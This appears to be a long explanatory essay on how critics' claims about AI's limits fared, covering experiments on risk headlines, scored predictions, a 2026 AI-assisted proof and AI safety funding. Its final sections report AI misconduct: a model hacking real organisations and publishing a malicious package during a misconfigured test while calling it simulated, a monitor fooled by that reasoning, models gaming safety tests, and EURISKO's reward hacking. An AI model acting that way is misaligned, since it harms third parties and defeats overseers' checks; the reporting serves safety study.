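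Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

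The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the ratings given by the group that read nothing. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many comparisons in the study. Researchers usually consider a difference statistically significant if this figure is below 0.05.

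| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

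Only one of the seven results suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The one clear effect was in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing present harms as well. In the third experiment, participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

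This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but it cannot show what years of such coverage would do. It also does not cover officials and funders, who have limited time and money to divide and may be the people critics such as Mitchell had most in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the charge of distraction largely unsupported in the wider debate, because attention to present harms had not fallen and had in some cases grown.

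### "It only predicts words"

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings crowd out other worries. For the history of impossibility arguments, it matters more whether reassurance works. No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether people become less concerned about AI after hearing that it is only predicting words.

The nearest evidence comes from a study of trust. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people to rate a language model's mental capacities, then let them revise their answers to a task after seeing its advice. People who thought the model intelligent followed its advice more, while those who attributed more feeling to it followed it slightly less. If hearing that a model "only predicts words" lowers people's opinion of its intelligence, it might therefore keep them from trusting the model too much, but it might also lead them to underestimate what the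 model could do. The study measured beliefs that people already held, so it cannot show what happens when somebody changes them.

Researchers could test this directly by describing an AI agent's abilities to all participants, telling a random half that it only predicts words, and then asking separately whether it feels, what damage it could do and whether the government should regulate it. In the 2023 figures, many people wanted to ban smarter-than-human AI without believing that any machine was sentient, which gives some reason to expect only a small effect on support for regulation. But a person who doubts that machines feel can still be reassured by hearing an expert dismiss what they do as prediction.

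## How the predictions turned out

By December 2026, machines had done most of the specific things that critics since 1960 had said they could not do. Judging the critics fairly takes care, because few of them wrote their claims as forecasts and many were right about the methods of their day.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) offer one way to score these predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They counted any statement about future AI that evidence could refute as a prediction, and looked for such statements even in philosophical arguments that seem to contain none. Examined this way, some arguments rule out less than they seem to. Bruce Edmonds, for example, used a mathematical result to show that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. This still allows a program that beats every person in every situation a person will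 ever meet, so it does not prove that AI is impossible.

Judging a claim fairly also means keeping to its original date and scope. Dreyfus's 1965 sentence about amateur chess, for example, described the programs of that time, so later programs cannot make it false. Armstrong and colleagues add that a judge should rely on what the critic wrote at the time, not on later reinterpretations, because people remember their predictions as better than they were.

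### The 2014 verdicts on Dreyfus and Searle

Armstrong and colleagues called Dreyfus's 1965 predictions "astoundingly prescient". Although he was an outsider to the field, he had foreseen that optimism about AI would fade and that ambiguous language would defeat the programs of the day, and he had given the right reasons. They thought he went wrong by pushing his predictions to extremes, especially when he wrote that the boundary of what computers could do might be near.

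Searle's Chinese Room sets no limit on behaviour, but they extracted three predictions from the intuitions behind it:

- Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning could help people design better AI.
- Symbolic AI would fail, because its builders credited simple programs with understanding.
- A project that used brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one that copied the mind's functions on an ordinary computer.

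They scored the predictions about philosophy and symbolic AI as correct, and thought it too early to judge the one about components. The decline of symbolic AI supports Searle's low opinion of it, but is poor evidence about philosophy, because engineers got past symbolic AI with more data and faster computers, not a better theory of meaning. The prediction about components now looks wrong, because the systems that hold conversations and prove theorems run on ordinary digital chips. These systems are neural networks, which borrow an idea from the brain, but Searle had already extended his argument to neural networks in 1990.

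McCarthy and the other organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth summer project on AI hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. In the 2014 study, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet achieved any of this. Language models now do the first three. As for self-improvement, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

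They also used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example of an achievement that nobody can date in advance because it needs insight. A mathematician and an AI proved it in November 2026. The example was still well chosen, because the date was hard to predict. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s when asked in July, and around 2035 a week before it was proved, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

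### Dreyfus's four areas, cell by cell

Dreyfus's 1965 classification is the easiest set of claims to check, because he stated what digital computers could do with each kind of activity. He was right that they would manage simple association (Area I) and make progress with simple formal problems (Area III). The table covers the other two areas. He called everyday activities without exact rules (Area II) totally intractable and expected only a little success with complex formal problems (Area IV).

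| Activity | Area | What settled it | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | IV | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov | 1997 |
| Go | IV | Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players | 2016 |
| Proofs in mathematics without a mechanical method | IV | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s | 1996 |
| Riddles and similar games | II | IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues rely on wordplay | 2011 |
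| Recognising distorted patterns | II | A neural network won the ImageNet photograph contest by a wide margin | 2012, with some failures even now |
| Translating everyday language | II | Google moved its translation service to neural networks | 2016, though no single result settled it |
| Open-ended problems | II | Nothing yet | Open |

Dreyfus was wrong about chess. He had argued that a program could not play well by "counting out", his term for checking possibilities one after another, without a human sense of where to look. Deep Blue won largely by counting out, at about 200 million positions a second, which supports Papert's reply that the difference between checkers and chess was one of quantity.

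AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned by playing against itself, worked more like what Dreyfus had in mind, although it still examined several orders of magnitude more positions than a human expert does. *Alchemy and AI*, a set of lecture slides (Wollowski, 2024), compares the way its network picks out promising moves with Dreyfus's fringe consciousness. Dreyfus was therefore right that a sense of what matters helps a player, but wrong that a digital computer could not acquire one.

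Dreyfus had set a clear standard for pattern recognition. A machine would have to recognise patterns that were "skewed, incomplete, deformed, and embedded in noise". It would also have to recognise members of a group that share no common trait, the way a person can tell that an unfamiliar painting is a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one. He thought a program could only search through longer and longer lists of traits. Wollowski points out that neural networks do not use such lists.

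Wollowski rated neural networks better than people at game playing, pattern recognition and translation, and worse only at problem solving. The translation rating depends on which people they are compared with, since a specialist in Russian contracts is much harder to outperform than the average person, who cannot translate between most pairs of languages at all.

Dreyfus was more accurate about timing than the people he criticised. None of the results in the table came before 1996, 29 years after Simon's deadline for a computer to become chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus was also right that programmers would not capture language or everyday vision in hand-written rules. But his forecast was about what digital computers could not do, and every system in the table ran on digital computers.

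### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's sentence "the box was in the pen" is no longer a good test, because scholars have quoted it so often that the answer may be in a language model's training data. New sentences of the same kind make better tests. In 2012 the computer scientist Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a set of them, the Winograd Schema Challenge. One reads, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." A reader has to know how containers work to say what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

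By 2019 the best language models answered about 90% of these questions correctly. Accidental clues in the wording may explain part of that score, but models have improved much since. Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could find the right meaning of "pen", and wrong in 1962 that automatic translation would never approach human quality. His more cautious statement, that such translation would not come in the foreseeable future, remained true for about half a century.

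He was right that the real obstacle was knowledge of the world, but he assumed that someone would have to write it down for the machine. Language models instead picked up much of it from text that people had written for other purposes.

### Penrose and the proofs of 2026

Penrose thought that human mathematical understanding goes beyond anything a program can reproduce. In 2026 AI produced results that make this much harder to believe. De Toffoli and Duede list several in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. OpenAI followed in September with a result on the equations of fluid flow, and in October with hundreds of solutions to other open questions. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

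The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Suppose each whole number *x* had a chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to *n*. The hypothesis is, in effect, that this estimate is never wrong by much more than √*n*. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,630 and the true number is 78,498, so the error is about 130, while √*n* is 1,000. Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved a weaker version. That version limits the error to about *n*^(7/8).

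The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in it (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Aaronson notes that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result checked in Lean, while several unchecked ones had failed.

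In an announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge said he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the matching situation for primes. Then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He singled out one of Claude's suggestions, about how long a chain of constructions the argument needed, as something that would astonish other mathematicians.

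The proof does not strictly refute Penrose. His argument from Gödel concerns truths that a given formal system cannot prove, and the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be provable in Lean. For the same reason, his argument was never a reason to expect machines to fail at problems like this one. Anyone who took it as a forecast that computers would lack mathematical insight was wrong, unless all the insight in this proof came from Alpöge.

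Armstrong and colleagues extracted from Lucas's version the prediction that self-reference would be a problem for advanced AI, and there is little sign that it has been. They also found that Lucas tacitly assumed a real program behaves like an ideal formal system that instantly proves everything it can, whereas real programs, like people, make mistakes and overlook things.

### How critics answered the Riemann proof

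Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI could have found it alone. He wrote that it took extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician over several months. It also relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which people had built up over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He likened the proof to Deep Blue's victory, which led to little outside chess.

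Marcus is right about the guidance, by Alpöge's own account. The result also partly supports him because Lean is the kind of symbolic software he has long urged researchers to combine with neural networks. His comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about law. "Could not have done it on its own" is a claim about capability, and an unaided proof of similar difficulty would refute it.

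Turing had predicted that critics would credit a machine's surprises to the person using it. Marcus's answer resembles that, but in 2024 he had already predicted, correctly, that AI would improve faster in subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, than elsewhere.

De Toffoli and Duede object instead that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that mathematicians can check it for themselves and learn from its ideas. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines of code. Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary language, which he said would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore reports that he later admitted this number was a joke and the true length was about 60,000 pages. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

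De Toffoli and Duede complain that readers do not understand what the machine wrote, whereas Searle denied that the machine itself understands. Their complaint would apply equally if a person had written the 17 million lines. It is also an old one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour map theorem with a computer calculation too long for anyone to follow. Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting their proof would change what mathematicians mean by a proof.

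De Toffoli and Duede therefore did not invent a new standard to deny AI its success, but their standard does not make the earlier predictions correct. Dreyfus expected digital computers to make little progress with this kind of mathematics, so a computer proof of its most famous conjecture counts against his prediction even if the proof is hard to read.

In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) pointed out in September that people already accept programs nobody understands. A neural network that tells cats from dogs counts as a program, although no one can explain how it does this from its numbers. Mathematicians may choose a stricter standard for proofs, but their choice does not affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

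In a lecture that summer, which McBurnett also quotes, Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining it well. Yates (2026) wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI had overtaken people in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Both can be right, and if they are, mathematicians are now in the position Wiener described in 1960, in which a machine finishes its task long before people work out how it did it.

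### Predictions about language models

In their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the message about the bear, which later models can answer, and the phrase "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 could not reliably complete the phrase, and they argued that no model trained purely on text could. OpenAI published its GPT-3 results weeks before Bender and Koller presented the paper. Given a few examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time.

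LeCun made a similar claim in January 2022, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. ChatGPT, released that November, could answer questions about such situations.

In 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical reason for expecting language models to fail. If each word a model adds has a probability *e* of introducing an error, then an answer of *n* words is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* = 0.001, a 100-word answer is right 90% of the time, but a 5,000-word answer is right less than 1% of the time. The formula is correct only if errors are independent and a model can never recover from one. Today's models often notice and correct their mistakes, and they complete tasks that require far more than 5,000 words. In January 2025 LeCun also predicted that within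 five years, so by 2030, nobody sensible would use such models as the central part of an AI system.

In March 2023, Noam Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in the *New York Times* that a program like ChatGPT "may well" misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to anyone. The sentence means that nobody can reason with him. People who tried the sentence found that ChatGPT could interpret it correctly.

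Chomsky's more important claim was that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and so reveal nothing about how people learn. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on English and on distorted versions of it, such as one with the words in random order. The models learned English more efficiently, which counts against Chomsky's claim as he stated it but does not show that models learn language as children do.

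Marcus has a mixed record. His article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and was wrong as a forecast of what AI would be able to do. He was right that the systems would remain unreliable. That year he also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would manage fewer than three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning any proof in the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. AI can now turn some very hard proofs into Lean, one such form, but it is too early to say who would win.

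### Forecasts that promised too much

Optimists had no better record over most of this period.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reifler, a translation researcher, 1957: a device will read a whole page at a glance | 1959 | Machines that read most typefaces arrived in the mid-1970s |
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
| Gelernter, who built a geometry program, 1960: machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | The 2020s |
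| Simon, 1965: machines will do any work a man can do | 1985 | Still not true |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will read scans better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Hospitals still train radiologists |

In 1959, even Bar-Hillel, who collected failed forecasts, repeated an estimate that a reliable page reader was five years away. Dreyfus noted that it had not arrived by 1965.

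Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions varied as widely as non-experts'.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked nine volunteers to assess 172 predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 for 2009. The volunteers judged the prediction true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments and false or weakly false in 46%, and they could not classify the rest. The researchers thought this impressive for such specific predictions, but Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 as correct.

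Recently, forecasters have more often erred in the other direction. In an exchange Mowshowitz describes, Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

### What still fails

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues measured AI progress for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's *time horizon* is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon of any model was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

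The trend is better established than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. A two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new employee, not for someone who already knows the project. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for three days.

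Models do worse where success is hard to define, which is what Dreyfus meant by open-ended problems. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) reports using language models a great deal in research but finding that they need considerable supervision. Before reading a promising argument critically, Idrissi asks two or three other models to find its faults.

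Models also still fail at some things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average for these five fell to 85.8%.

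If a model got 3% of its answers wrong at random, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time, since 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster on certain questions. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers were on visual perception tasks, and that letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. Some of the visual tasks involve reading distorted writing, so neural networks have not fully mastered even the pattern recognition that Dreyfus described in 1965.

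Models score lower on the exam than they would on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual human testers, who were not asked to answer 16 times in a row, answered 90.8% of a sample of the questions correctly, a smaller share than the best models got right on a single try.

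## Did the arguments delay safety work or improve it?

We can't judge whether critics harmed safety work by whether they were right about machines. We need to know when people began to fund that work and what had stopped them earlier.

### Money and people

The first forty years offer almost no funding to count. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Seb Farquhar, 2017) starts its figures in 2014, when MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford did nearly all the work on a combined $1.75 million. The figures below for 2017 to 2023 come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, and the last two rows add up what the main grant-makers have reported or announced.

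| Year | Money for AI safety | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Two institutes |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | The same institutes, with the first industry researchers |
| 2016 | Perhaps $6.6 million | More than 50 organisations |
| 2017 | About $9 million | An estimate made early that year |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Donors in the effective altruism movement |
| 2023 | About $80 million | Three philanthropic funds |
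| 2025 | More than $500 million | About ten funders, with some double counting |
| 2026 | About $1.8 billion | What such funders expected to give |

These figures are not consistent across years, because the early rows count what organisations spent and the later ones count what donors gave, and a donor may award five years of money at once. One funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), accounts for most of the last two rows. The table also mostly leaves out companies' own safety teams. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the teams at four companies cost $32 million a year, within a range of $19 million to $54 million. That estimate multiplies guessed team sizes by typical salaries and roughly doubles the result for overheads. Still, the table shows a rise of about three hundredfold between 2014 and 2025, which no plausible correction would remove.

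The number of people working on AI safety also grew, from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in September 2025, with some 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and advocacy. The count relies on rough estimates and includes only organisations that work openly on AI safety. It listed 10 people at Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, for example, but a member of the centre counted 18. It also leaves out researchers elsewhere, who now write most of the papers. One database, which uses a language model to identify safety papers by title and abstract, has 9 from 2019 and 954 from 2026. Only 150 of the 954 involved specialised safety organisations or funders.

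Spending on AI as a whole was always far larger than spending on safety. Investors put about $5 billion into AI startups in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, or roughly $760 for every dollar of safety work. A total for 2026 is harder to find. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) gives an underestimate because it leaves out the research budgets and data centres of large public companies. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a critic's list on which Anthropic alone has deals for $500 billion of computing power. That is nearly 300 times what the main safety funders expected to give in 2026, though the deals are presumably spread over many years. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, answered that such deals were ordinary business.

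### What researchers remember

The argument that scepticism delayed safety work starts with the long gap after Wiener's 1960 warning and the recollections of people who tried to raise the issue during it. Russell has called AI both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s, but Air Mail reports that "no one much listened" until ChatGPT was released.

One researcher who began a doctorate in machine learning in the 2010s remembers AI scientists dismissing *Superintelligence* as "philosophy". Some wrote Russell off as a relic of symbolic AI, the school that Dreyfus had attacked. By about 2016 the open mockery had mostly given way to politeness. When the researcher told strangers at conferences about working on stopping AI from killing everyone, they would call it cool and describe their own projects. The researcher compared this to how people treat a cult member.

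People on one side of a dispute wrote these recollections years later, but their accounts match what the other side said at the time. Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars was public, and Selman admitted that the 2009 panel had found the warnings too alarmist. Ridicule of this kind probably kept some people out of the field, though nobody in these accounts describes losing a job or a grant. A student who quietly chose another subject would leave no testimony. The best-documented career losses in this history are those of Gebru and Mitchell, critics of language models who left Google.

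The researcher most often heard that real AI was too far off and that other problems were more pressing, so the testimony also gives little support to the idea that impossibility arguments delayed safety work. By the researcher's account, Yoshua Bengio first called the concern nonsense and later came to think that a few people should work on it. The official documents follow the same pattern. The White House report of 2016 set superintelligence aside as distant, and members who thought the warning in the EU guidelines of 2019 was unrealistic got it removed.

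If AI researchers had welcomed Yudkowsky's institute when it opened in 2000, the growth that began in 2014 might have started in the early 2000s. This testimony can therefore support a delay of at most a little over a decade, and scepticism would be only one of several causes of that delay.

### What the timing suggests

The timing of funding for safety work suggests that impossibility arguments were not the main obstacle. If they had been, money should have arrived when somebody refuted them or when they went out of fashion, regardless of what machines could do at the time. Critics answered Searle in 1980, in the same issue of the journal that printed his paper, but no funding followed. Funding started to grow in 2014, although Searle had not conceded anything and published his review of Bostrom that October.

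New arguments for concern explain the timing of the growth in AI safety work better than impressive machines do. Farquhar dates the field's growth from the publication of *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Spending on AI safety nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, when no program could hold a sensible conversation, which is hard to explain if only impressive machines attract safety money.

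Much of Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* was not new. Good had published the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Yudkowsky's institute had promoted it since the early 2000s on very little money. By 2014 neural networks had begun to recognise images and speech, and Selman gave this as the reason his colleagues changed their minds. The book most likely succeeded because it reached people who had just seen AI start to work.

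Later growth in safety work followed advances in AI more closely than it followed the philosophical debate, which remained unsettled. The number of technical safety researchers rose slowly from 2010 to 2020, when GPT-3 was released, and quickly after that. Work on policy sped up around 2023. The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT.

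Forecasts that advanced AI was far off would produce much the same pattern, because each surprising model also made people expect the next ones sooner. A funder in 1990 had reason to wait both because systems were weak and because advanced AI was forecast to be distant, so we can't separate the two effects by looking at the dates.

A shortage of experiments also explains part of the delay. Researchers could not test how to supervise a capable learning system before one existed, and most safety work before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was theoretical. But this explanation is easy to exaggerate, because there was relevant behavior to study decades earlier. In 1983 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described EURISKO, a program that invented rules of thumb and scored them by their usefulness. One of its rules earned a nearly perfect score by adding its own name to the list of rules credited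 with a discovery. This was reward hacking, but hardly anyone thought it worth studying for safety's sake until *Concrete Problems* made it a research topic 33 years later.

Commercial incentives, by contrast, would lead companies to spend too little on safety even after they accept that the danger is real. The record since 2023 fits this prediction well. The heads of the leading laboratories have warned about the danger, but the laboratories have continued to build more powerful systems. Their safety teams cost about $32 million a year when Anthropic alone had raised more than $7 billion.

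Luck also affected the funding figures, which partly reflect when a few sympathetic donors became rich. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook. In 2017, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, people made rich by high cryptocurrency prices donated to MIRI, and in 2021 an anonymous holder of cryptocurrency gave it $15.6 million.

### Rutherford and Szilard

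People who think scepticism is dangerous often cite Rutherford's "moonshine" remark about atomic power, as Dafoe and Russell did. Rutherford made the remark in a speech in Leicester on 11 September 1933. He was referring to a particular method, firing protons at atoms, which used far more energy than it released because nearly all the protons missed.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in *The Times* the next day and was irritated. While walking in London, he thought of using neutrons instead. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could start two more. After 80 doublings, there would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ reactions at once, roughly one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium.

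Rutherford's confident dismissal sped up the work because it annoyed Szilard, who was able to answer it. It also does not seem to have caused much of the later delay. Szilard did not know which element to use, and the ones he tried failed. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium atoms in 1934 without realising it, and chemists in Berlin did not recognise the effect until December 1938.

The comparison with AI holds in one respect. Rutherford was right about the method he knew, as Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules, and in each case a different method overcame the difficulty. But Szilard knew he had to measure whether an element gives off more neutrons than it absorbs. In March 1939, within months of the discovery of fission in Berlin, he and Walter Zinn found that uranium does. Wiener and Good had no such measurement to make, and in 1965 nobody could tell a sceptic what experiment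 would show that a learning machine was going to escape control.

Szilard's preparations were also mixed. He assigned his patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret, and in 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish their results, but a group in Paris published anyway. That August he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Taking a danger seriously early can start a race to build the dangerous thing, and several of today's AI laboratories began with a similar fear of what others would build.

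### What the critics gave to testing

The strongest case that the critics improved safety work is in documentation. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, explaining what it was for, which uses to avoid, how they had tested it and how often it failed for different groups of people. In 2018, Gebru and others had proposed similar "datasheets" for training data, based on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic parts. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman also proposed something similar for language data in 2018.

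These proposals influenced current practice. A footnote in OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a long account of the model's risks and tests, cites model cards as an inspiration. Laboratories now describe worrying behaviour in their models mainly in system cards.

The critics of AI hype deserve credit for model cards, but their theory of meaning does not, because none of this work required anyone to believe that machines cannot understand. In 2018, Gebru helped show that commercial programs misjudged the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women in photographs, but of no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Someone who thought the programs generally understood faces would have had the same reason to publish that fault.

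Doubts about understanding more plausibly led to another kind of test, which checks whether a model got its score by a shortcut. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao studied a language model called BERT that had scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, only three points below untrained people. They suspected that it had not understood the arguments, and found that it relied on clues such as the word "not", which appeared more often in correct answers. When they balanced the questions so that these clues no longer helped, its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

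Psychologists and AI developers thought of such checks too. Psychologists have looked for hidden cues since 1907, when Oskar Pfungst showed that Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was reading its questioners' posture. Developers had their own reasons to check whether a benchmark was contaminated, meaning that the test questions had leaked into the training data. OpenAI searched for such leaks before it published GPT-3 and admitted that a bug had let some through. Scepticism about machine understanding probably made these tests more common and stricter, but they would have existed without it.

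The habit matters more now than it did in 2019, because the scores now concern safety. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks for good behaviour. A model may also behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

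Claims that machines cannot judge helped to produce Europe's law on automated decisions and the talks on autonomous weapons. No other kind of impossibility argument has had comparable results. Warnings against anthropomorphism, the habit of treating machines as if they were people, are harder to link to a particular rule or test. A mistake that Anthropic made in 2026 shows their value most clearly.

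### Four break-ins in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In September it reported a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left it connected.

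The most serious case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. It could not open an email account without a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number, then found a free email service instead. It used the address to publish a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install their software. Fifteen systems installed the package. One leaked passwords, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

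Throughout the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. In July Anthropic took this as evidence that the model had believed the environment was simulated. Anthropic then tested this by restarting the run at various points and altering the evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was conclusive. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

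Weizenbaum and Bender had warned about this error of treating fluent text as a sincere report from somebody's mind. An automated monitor that searched the model's reasoning for sabotage made the same error when Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 run. It raised no alarm because the reasoning described the damage as simulated. More suspicion of what models write about themselves would have helped in both cases, and it does not require deciding whether models have beliefs.

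The opposite error is to blame the behaviour on configuration alone. According to the critic's list that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from this claim. Configuration cannot be the whole explanation, because *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a British government test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even though the testers had given it internet access on purpose. A reader who is sure that programs cannot have goals will find it natural to blame only the configuration. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic reasoned that way, since in its first account the company had, if anything, credited the model with too much of a mind.

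### How well prepared the laboratories are

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

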